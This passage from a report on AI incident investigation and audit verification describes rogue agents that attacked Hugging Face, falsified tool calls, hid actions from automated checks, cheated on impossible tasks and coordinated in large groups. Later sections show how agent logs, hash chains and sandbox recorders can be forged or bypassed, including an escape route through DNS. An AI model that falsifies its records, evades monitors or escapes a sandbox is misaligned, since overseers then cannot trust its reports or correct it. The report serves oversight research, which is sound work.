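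Every falsified call that METR found was a small and obvious test. METR expects there were more, because its automated search missed several cases that the investigators knew about. It could not rule out subtler falsification, though it would have expected some intermediate cases if agents had progressed from crude tests to hiding whole operations. Agents also tried to delete earlier parts of their records, but METR found no case in which this changed the transcripts it was reading.

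The falsified transcripts are still good evidence of what the model wrote, including its reasoning. METR searched for agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. But a falsified tool call is not evidence of what the machine did. The agents had to take visible steps to set up the falsification, so a careful reader can find the point after which the results are unreliable, though it is easy to miss in a transcript millions of tokens long.

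Replay would miss the problem for the same reason it misses tool outputs forged by a provider. Here the agents under investigation did the forging, so even an honest provider can hand over an inaccurate record.

Investigators therefore need records that the agents could not change, ideally from an outside party. Hugging Face had such records. Its own forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR used Hugging Face's and OpenAI's timelines for some technical details of the break-in. It could compare the accounts directly in one case, where Hugging Face said that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July and the transcripts show them losing access at that time.

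### Using AI to read the evidence

Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysis agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face, and rated each example from 1 to 5. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked as many of the important claims as they could.

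The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. For three of the 12 searches, the investigators did not have time to read much of the analysis of the full set of transcripts.

The agents also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. One attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the first might even have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the submission. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem with the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous".

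Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis also created a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. Repeating some of the searches with another developer's model would have been a useful check, although the two models could both miss the same evidence.

In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, called it a "slop-vestigation", only half joking. The team learned of the falsified tool calls, and of an agent that had coordinated much of the work, only on the third visit. He thinks AI agents' ability to pursue large misaligned projects is growing faster than people's ability to understand what the agents are doing.

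Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that this investigation was a real-world test of using AI to counter rogue AI, and that the approach fell short. This seems a little harsh, since three people could not have read the material in six days without AI. But the analysis was much better at finding things than at showing that they were absent. A person could look up a suspicious message that an analysis agent had found, but would have had to read everything the agent had read to check its report that agents hardly ever planned to deceive people.

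### Which of the seven questions did the evidence answer?

| Question | What the investigators found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | HPIM (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Good, if OpenAI labelled the transcripts correctly |
| What were their instructions? | To solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified flaw | Good |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the main board on 8 July, and the attack took off on 11 July | Good from 8 July, weak for June |
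| How did they reason? | Most wanted to learn about the scorer | Good for common patterns, weaker for main motives |
| Did they hide their actions? | Yes, mostly from automated checks | Good that it happened, weak on how often |
| Did they work together? | Yes, in projects involving hundreds of agents | Very good |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat | Plausible but untested |

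The evidence is strongest on collaboration, because the board and the transcripts support each other. An agent's message appears on the board, in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, and often in the transcripts of agents that read it.

The evidence on motives is weaker. An analysis agent examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, so most had both motives. It judged that about 60% cared most about the scorer and about 30% about solutions or records, but METR found this distinction often ambiguous and did not have time to check the labels carefully. Even so, the transcripts are good evidence against the early public account that the agents simply wanted to steal the answers.

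The investigators had one transcript of events before 6 July. It came from the first agent believed to have gained administrator rights over the software store, on 26 June. OpenAI had erased the earlier message board when it replaced the store on 6 July. OpenAI attested that the investigators were missing no critical steps from between 26 June and 6 July. METR also had to rely on OpenAI's statement that HPIM was a research model not intended for release.

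The last question is whether impossible tasks caused the behaviour, and the investigators could not run an experiment to test this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes some supporting evidence from OpenAI's own report, which found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. But establishing the cause would require running HPIM on comparable tasks that it could solve and checking whether it still looked for ways to cheat.

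### Was the investigation independent?

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood, one of the two organisations involved, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July, probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected secrecy as an excuse, saying that outside experts examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property.

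METR again acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies, and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said these concerns had affected its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings. It called the exercise an excellent precedent.

The critics are right about the scope. OpenAI set the dates, which excluded the later break-in to its own systems. Within that scope, there is little sign that OpenAI tried to hide anything. It helped show that its first set of transcripts was badly incomplete, then supplied a much better one.

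But OpenAI did not have to do so. On 3 August the investigators had offered to publish using the data they already had, as long as they could describe the gaps, and OpenAI had accepted. If it had not changed course nine days later, the published report would have missed the falsified tool calls and much of how the agents had organised themselves.

The terms of such visits also vary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate review at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August, to which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and they used its devices. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report, published only a broad summary, and had no right to disclose redactions independently. They found several weaknesses in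 OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

METR had already described the access it would want after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
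- read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments in which the incident took place
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training

For a still more thorough investigation, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

In August the investigators had interviews and nearly complete transcripts for one week, but they could not run HPIM or search its training data. With access to the model, they could have tested whether impossible tasks led it to cheat and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They might also learn from training records how the behaviour developed, since OpenAI has disclosed that agents were already using unsanctioned message boards during training in May. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months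 and that a narrower one can provide basic facts sooner. OpenAI had good reason to lock HPIM away, but if it has kept the encrypted weights, investigators could still run the model later in a properly isolated environment.

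## Does a signed log prove what an agent did?

The investigators at OpenAI relied mainly on the agents' transcripts, a type of log. If OpenAI's software had signed every entry as it wrote it, the signatures would have shown that nobody changed the transcripts afterwards, but not that the entries were true or that none were missing. How much a log proves depends largely on who wrote it and on whether anyone else kept a record of the same run.

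### What a log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task, the instructions and the tools the agent may use. The execution is a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and receives the result, sometimes thousands of times. The outputs are the agent's final answer and its grade, which should come with the grader's rubric and decision.

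The *harness*, rather than the model, writes this log. The harness is the program that runs tools on the model's behalf, and whoever operates the agent usually controls it.

A log can list every action and still lack what the auditor needs. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but not the query or the data returned. The paper also shows that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. If an agent needs approval before sending an email but the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule.

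### What a score hides

When a company publishes an evaluation score without the logs, outsiders cannot tell how the agent earned it. Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline to show how much this can matter. In this test, an agent must follow a policy document while handling requests from a simulated airline customer. The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent completes on all five attempts.

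The researchers read the logs of 13 models, with AI judges doing the first pass, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine of these, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The researchers began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises any average. The two figures imply an average score of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks, so the result depends on whether those tasks really were broken. They checked each one by hand, and later learned that another group had already found many of the same problems.

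In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy, for example by giving an undeserved refund. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their overall scores were about the same.

Scores can be too high as well as too low. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found the answers to security puzzles on blogs, or copied a bug fix from a later version of the project. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent supplied with the original τ-Bench had real test questions among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this only from the logs. The paper also points out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

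Some of the 998 refusals in the 3 March score could have similar problems. In some, a tool might have broken before the model could answer. In others, the model might have written in its reasoning that this looked like a test. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs from their internal evaluations, with restricted access where the logs contain trade secrets, personal data or test questions.

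One objection is that someone has to read all these logs, and AI judges make mistakes. The researchers reply that spotting a specific behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and recommend checking the judges against human reviewers. The analysis agents in the OpenAI investigation were too trusting, which suggests that those human checks are essential.

### What a hash chain can show

Logs are useful evidence only if they are accurate, and the most common protection is a hash chain. Suppose an agent is fixing a bug, and the harness writes three entries:

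1. The agent ran the tests.
2. Three tests failed.
3. The agent told the user about the failures.

With a hash function H, the harness computes:

- h1 = H(entry 1)
- h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
- h3 = H(h2, entry 3)

It sends h3, the *head* of the chain, to an auditor. If someone later changes entry 2 to "all tests passed", h2 changes, and so does h3. The new h3 no longer matches the auditor's copy. Deleting entry 2 has the same effect.

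But the harness could have written "all tests passed" in entry 2 from the start and computed h2 and h3 from that. It could also have left out entry 2 and chained the other two. In both cases the chain would verify and the auditor's copy of the head would match, because the harness computed the head from the false record.

The auditor needs the copy even to detect later edits. Without it, someone could remove entry 3 without being detected, because h1 and h2 still form a valid chain, or change entry 2 and recompute the later hashes. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports both weaknesses in the log of its biosecurity screening system for AI agents. The software can check the log against a head and an entry count stored elsewhere, but its developers do not run such a store.

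The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what agents may do, also lets operators store the head elsewhere. Its chain covers a hash of each entry's content rather than the content itself, so an operator can erase old private data and still verify the chain. This would be useful for a log that a company has to redact.

Signing a log's entries protects them only from people who lack the signing key. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) describe a signed ledger that their company is running in private pilots. They admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone with an earlier export of the ledger would notice.

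Keeping a tamper-evident log adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action in advance and writing the record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log whose hashes go onto a blockchain, and explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals. The system protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do.

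*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that a signed log is more useful for refuting claims than for supporting them. Suppose a provider claims that its agent never exceeded its permissions. If the auditor has a complete list of those permissions, one authenticated entry recording a forbidden action can disprove the claim. A log with no forbidden actions cannot prove it, because the provider could have omitted one and every remaining entry would still verify.

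### Do deployed agents keep checkable records?

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, which the framework itself wrote, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the remaining framework partial credit where the first model gave none. The study's human reviewers did not check these judgements.

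The researchers then added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added an invented statement that all the tests had passed. The hash chains from all 28 runs passed verification.

Records can also lose information without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of the unmodified program with GPT-5.5, the records of 19 lacked calls the model had made. The missing calls made up 9% of the total, and nothing in the records indicated a gap.

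### Can a careful reader spot a false record?

In the main experiment, five harnesses each ran fourteen coding tasks twice, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. Three models then read the 140 records and tried to identify the fault in the code the agent had worked on. Sonnet 5 found the fault in 91% of runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 74%. When they saw only the final code, none exceeded 17%.

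But the readers overestimated how much of their cited evidence went beyond the agent's own account. Gemini put this share at about 96%, when it was actually 41%. For all three models, at most 22% of the cited passages came from outside the harness.

The researchers then copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one entry in each copy. They refined the alterations until Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Each reader then saw one version at a time and judged whether someone had altered it. Twenty people did the same, with three people judging each copy.

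| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Genuine records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only by also flagging a large share of the genuine records. Sonnet had the fewest false alarms but missed half of the alterations.

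Missing entries were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts of its runs, Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply but also 5 of 13 honest ones, and DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of the 14 honest ones. Sonnet rejected all 14 records that contained the invented statement about tests. That statement described a test run whose output was nowhere in the record, so a reader could find the inconsistency. DeepSeek rejected 11 of these 14 records, the same number as for the honest ones.

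### Comparing two records of the same run

Dai and colleagues propose a *second writer*, a program outside the harness's control that keeps its own ledger of the run. A harness has to communicate with the model and act on the computer, so the ledger records every request to the model and every reply, along with every process that starts and every file that changes.

A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. It reports ledger messages that are missing from the record as omissions, and record entries that have no match in the ledger as invented or changed. Suppose the harness sent the model a message saying that three tests had failed, but wrote "all tests passed" in its record. The program would report the message about the failures as an omission, and "all tests passed" as invented or changed.

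The program needs a short rule for dividing each type of record into entries, and a list of exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before starting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. It correctly reported missing messages in 15 of the unaltered records, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. Every record failed when compared with the ledger of a different task, which shows that the rules were not passing records merely because they were too lenient.

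An earlier test used 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek, and the comparison caught 109. With the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the program also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model and so never appears in the ledger's messages. The researchers then added exemptions that reduced the false alarms to one, but they had already read the records, so the test with GPT-5.5 is better evidence.

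The comparison covered only three harnesses at first. When the researchers ran the other two under the same rules, it detected 52 of 56 alterations. It detected five of those 52 only after the researchers corrected how their script read one harness's database.

### What the ledger misses

The harmless cause of those false alarms is also a weakness, because a harness can change a run's last tool output and the ledger has no copy to compare it with. One of the two alterations missed in the GPT-5.5 test was of this kind. The comparison also excludes the prompts that the harness writes, because no independent party witnesses them.

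A dishonest harness could exploit the matching rules too. The researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add 100 false entries that would pass. The comparison caught all 65 entries that contained new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine message from elsewhere in the record, as a harness might repeat an early "all tests passed" after a later failure. A stricter rule, which in most cases lets each ledger message match only one entry, caught all 50 attempts in a second round. But it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where the original rule had flagged none.

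The harness can also give the model the same false result that it puts in the record. In 14 runs, the researchers intercepted a test's results and changed any failure to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The ledger's copy of the model's messages then contained the false result too. But the ledger also had the test program's *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it finishes to indicate success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. Such a check might also expose some of the tool results that OpenAI's agents falsified, if the agents could not access the ledger.

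It is unclear how well the method would work on longer runs. The study's runs lasted at most seven minutes, whereas OpenAI's agents worked for days and wrote transcripts of several million tokens. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although the researchers calculate that 1.08 times would be enough.

### Who could be the second writer?

Dai and colleagues assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. In an audit of an AI company, the company itself would often run the ledger, and it could change both the ledger and the record so that they match. A second writer is much more useful if the company does not control it.

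#### The company that serves the model

Many businesses run agents on a model that another company serves, and that company may keep its own copies of the requests and replies. Dai and colleagues retrieved the stored copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, they could retrieve copies of only about 73% of the calls.

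If the business and the model company colluded, they could delete the same call from both records, and comparing the two would not reveal the deletion. The copies also leave out anything the agent's software does without the model, and any calls to a different model. A second record doesn't help when a developer tests its own model, as on 3 March or in the OpenAI incident, because the same company holds both.

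#### The services that an agent uses

An agent often acts through other organisations' services, such as a bank or an email host. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives. The protocol, called Sello, works like this:

1. The agent sends the service a request with an authorisation token, which includes an encryption key belonging to the agent's owner.
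2. The service carries out the request or refuses it. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and adds it to a *transparency log*, a public Merkle tree whose root independent witnesses also sign.
4. The owner looks up the receipts for that token and compares them with the agent's own log.

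The agent's operator cannot forge a receipt because the operator does not have the service's key. Generating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in Figuera's tests, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes receipts that the agent's own software signs. These expose a model that invents a tool call, because the model lacks the key needed to produce a valid receipt. They do not protect against a dishonest operator, who controls the software and the key.

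With Sello, a service that colludes with the operator can sign a false receipt. Figuera responds that a real action often involves several services, so an owner should be suspicious if only one of them has a receipt for it. This check gives the owner a reason to investigate, but not a cryptographic guarantee. If every service colludes, the owner cannot detect the false receipts.

An action that involves no participating service leaves no receipt, so an empty log looks the same whether the agent did nothing or worked elsewhere. The log's operator could also leave out receipts when the owner looks them up. If it returned only ten of twenty, all ten would still verify. The owner could prevent this by downloading the whole log, or make it harder by having services send their receipts to several independent logs.

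In an audit, the provider may own the agent and could withhold receipts it has decrypted. But anyone with the token can find the encrypted receipts in the public log, so an auditor could count them and ask for the missing ones. The count would miss any calls the provider made with a second, undisclosed token. The larger problem for now is adoption. Figuera puts it at zero in 2026 and says that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

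#### The boundary of a sandbox

A recorder can also sit at the edge of the isolated environment where the agent works. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent in a small virtual machine with no network card. The agent can reach the outside only through channels that the host computer controls. A separate program approves or refuses each incoming command, each network connection and each outgoing file change, and signs a record of its decision.

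If the signing program stops responding, the system refuses every new command and connection. If it loses an important record, it shuts down the machine and tries to note the gap. This helps a reader judge whether the log is complete, because otherwise they can rarely tell whether an event missing from the log never happened or wasn't recorded.

The signed log records only what crosses the boundary of the agent's environment. If an agent runs a script containing a hundred commands, the log contains one signed command, plus whatever the script does at the boundary. The system also records which websites the agent contacts, but on most encrypted connections it cannot see what the agent sends. An approved site that fetches pages for its visitors could pass that data to an unapproved one.

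Agents may also find a route that the designers overlooked. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report about an agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The sandbox's network filter did not cover DNS. Tracekit Box blocks that route because its virtual machine cannot make DNS lookups. It passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but nobody has yet tested it against a capable agent that is trying to escape.

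A host operator that controls the signing program could still forge the record. In all the runs Ghosh reports, the signing program ran under the same user account as the rest of the system, so another program on that account could have signed false entries. An outside witness that signs the log at intervals would expose later changes to it, but not entries that were false when first written. Hardware attestation could help by showing which recording program was running.

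If the 3 March evaluation were repeated, the auditor could be the second writer by running a recorder between the provider's harness and the model's server. If the provider then sent 1,200 requests and reported only 1,000, the recorder's log would include all 1,200. If the provider did not want dangerous answers to leave its premises, the recorder could keep hashes of them instead of the text. But the provider could still run another evaluation on a server that the recorder does not cover, and comparing the two records would not reveal it because it would appear in neither.

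## What does running an audit inside a hardware enclave prove?

Hardware enclaves are meant to let outsiders confirm which software is running on a provider's machine, so that the provider cannot secretly change a recorder or an audit program. They also let two parties use secret data together without showing it to each other. If the provider and the auditor repeated the 3 March evaluation in an enclave, the provider would load its weights, the auditor would load 1,000 new questions, and the enclave would release only the score.

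Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and in transit, but the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out that a cloud company can still read the memory of the machines it rents out. An enclave encrypts that memory, using keys that stay inside the processor. Current versions, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can protect a whole virtual machine, and some Nvidia GPUs offer similar protection.

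### How an outsider checks an enclave

*Remote attestation* is the procedure by which an outsider confirms what an enclave is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. Together these hashes form the *measurement*.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private.
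3. The auditor sends a random number, called a *nonce*.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the public key and the nonce. Its signing key comes from secrets that the manufacturer put into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates vouching for it.
5. The auditor checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the expected value.
6. If everything matches, the auditor encrypts the test questions so that only this enclave can read them, and sends them.

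The nonce stops the provider from reusing an old report. The public key stops the provider from showing the auditor a report from a genuine enclave and then receiving the auditor's questions on a different machine.

The auditor also needs to know which software the expected measurement belongs to. Trask and colleagues publish the source code and use a build process that always produces the same file from the same code, so anyone can rebuild the software and calculate the measurement. If the provider substituted different software, one honest person who rebuilt the published code and got a different measurement could expose the substitution. Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, which are closed-source, but the auditor already has to trust the manufacturer for the signature.

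The approved software must also prevent interference after the auditor's check. If it included a remote login service, an administrator could log in and change the program. Enclave systems therefore leave out logins, keyboards and screens, and restrict what programs can send out.

### What a valid report establishes

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes using enclaves when a public agency scores grant applications with AI. Bicakci explains that attestation can show that the approved model and scoring rules processed the unmodified application and that nobody altered the result, but not that the result was fair or scientifically correct.

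The same limits would apply to a new version of the 3 March evaluation in which the approved program hashes the weights, gives the model all 1,000 questions, grades the answers and signs the score together with the hashes.

| Question | What the signed result would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Weights with this hash, run by this code, gave the answers | Whether the public gets the same weights |
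| Accuracy | The program calculated this score from those answers | Whether its grading rule recognises a partial answer as compliance |
| Completeness | The program counted every question it received | What the provider ran on other machines |
| Generality | The result for these questions | Other questions, and later versions of the model |

An enclave could not verify the original evaluation, because no enclave was running on 3 March. The provider could now load the old transcripts into an enclave and have an approved program count the refusals, but the program would count any forged refusals along with the real ones.

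### Linking the audited model to the public one

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that covers both the audit and the service people use afterwards. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data, which the provider never sees. The provider keeps its weights secret from both of them. Everything runs on rented machines, and users want to know whether the model answering them is the one that the auditor tested. The protocol has three steps:

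1. **Preparation (optional).** If the model is too large for the audit enclave, the provider loads it into another enclave that makes a quantized version. This enclave publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the smaller version.
2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor each check the audit enclave's report, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single overall result. It publishes a statement linking that result to the hashes of the model and the tests in a transparency log.
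3. **Use.** Another enclave serves the public. It fetches the audit statement, hashes the model that the provider loads, and shuts down if the hashes differ. Each user receives an answer with a signed statement linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

A user who gets a harmful answer could take that statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly prove after an accident that an audited model had been driving.

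The protocol makes it harder for the provider to repeat a test and report only the best score. The auditor has to encrypt the questions for each new enclave, so the provider cannot run the audit again without the auditor's help. If the provider cut the connection to suppress a bad result, the auditor would know that an audit had started but never finished.

The preparation step offers less assurance because it shows only that the smaller model came from the larger one, not that the two behave alike. A provider that audits the small model and serves the large one is still asking users to accept a result for a different model. The published pseudocode also leaves the audit result out of the data that the enclave signs. Anyone implementing the protocol would have to add it for the signature to protect the score.

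The third step requires providers to serve the public from enclaves, and users' software to check the reports. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model this way and publishes the approved versions of its model, software and instructions. Anthropic has published design principles for a similar system. If a provider serves the public from ordinary machines, an enclave audit shows which weights were tested, but the auditor needs other methods to find out whether customers get the same ones.

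### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (provoking toxic replies). They compared this setup with the same model on ordinary processors and with a 16-bit version on a GPU.

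| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10% but roughly doubled the cost, because it required renting a larger machine. By the prices in the paper's table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's own figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave.

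At these rates, 1,000 answers of 250 tokens each would still cost only about $15, though they would take about 38 hours. The larger problem was that the enclave had no GPU and could hold only a small model.

Enclaves that include GPUs have largely removed this obstacle. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The enclave added about 7% to the running time in normal use and about 33% when the testers also recorded the model's activations. Most of the difference arose because the recording software turned off a standard GPU optimization. McCann-Sayles and Verma work with Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used, so independent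 measurements would be useful.

Recording activations could give auditors some of the benefits of white-box access without a copy of the weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would let evaluators study a model's internals. The paper also proposes controls on what leaves the enclave, because activations could reveal the model's design.

### Has anyone audited a frontier company's model this way?

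Google announced the first such test of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with the institute's own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

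The main purpose of running the audit inside an enclave was to keep test questions out of training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of test questions in the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

In the pilot, Google also did not want to reveal all the code that runs its model, and evaluators may want to hide how they grade answers. But if one side hides its code, the other side cannot read it to check that it doesn't copy their data out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. Those functions do ordinary calculations, such as adding arrays of numbers, and cannot send anything over a network. Neither side's code runs until both have approved it.

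An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had anything to protect. The 2026 pilot was an advance because both sides brought material they wanted to keep secret. But it used Flash-Lite, the smallest model in the Gemini 2.5 family, and the published accounts come from organisations that took part. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't prove that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to customers.

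### Letting a language model read the evidence

Benchmarks suit enclaves because a short program can produce the score. But many audit questions, such as whether a company's code does what its safety report says, require judgment. In *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), a language model in an enclave reads the private material and answers questions about it.

The owner of the material first hashes every file, so it cannot swap files during the audit. An outside party then asks questions, and the model searches and reads the files to answer them. A simple filter lets through only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each question and each file the model reads goes into a hash chain that both the owner and the enclave sign.

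A choice of four answers reveals at most two bits of information, because log₂ 4 = 2. A session limited to 40 questions can therefore leak at most 80 bits, which is too little to copy a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights. But short secrets can be valuable too. Eight yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the number of layers in a model with up to 256 layers, so the owner should also consider the content of each question.

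Rowstron tested the method on the public code of 21 computer science papers. The system concluded that the code implemented the paper for 18 of them, and answered "partial" for two and "no" for one. Rowstron inspected these last three verdicts and judged them correct. When the system received the wrong paper for each codebase, it answered "no" all 21 times. This was a fairly easy test, since a random paper usually describes a different system. Rowstron's audit of a draft of Rowstron's own paper was a harder test, and the system detected that the code lacked the question limits the draft described.

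The system was less reliable on three broader questions: whether the code was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. None of these questions depends on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed when Rowstron supplied the wrong paper. Rowstron describes this as less than 20%, which is true only if the total includes the questions about the paper.

As a further check, Rowstron gave Google's coding tool Gemini CLI full access to the code. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 verdicts or the reasons for them, all on the broader questions. In one case, the system had called a codebase complete, but the tool found that its source files were empty skeletons. The comparison could easily have missed other errors, because both systems used Gemini models and the tool could see the first system's verdicts.

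In these experiments, Rowstron tested the questioning method in an emulated enclave because the computer did not support a real one. The model that read the code ran on Google's servers, so using this setup on private code would mean trusting Google with whatever the model read. A smaller model could run entirely inside the enclave, but it would probably make more mistakes.

An outsider learns little from a measurement if the program's code is private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which a model inside an enclave reads the code, looks for flaws and backdoors, and publishes a score tied to the code's hash. Outsiders who later saw that hash in an attestation would know that the program had passed a review, although they would have to trust the model's judgment.

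### Signing a plan in advance

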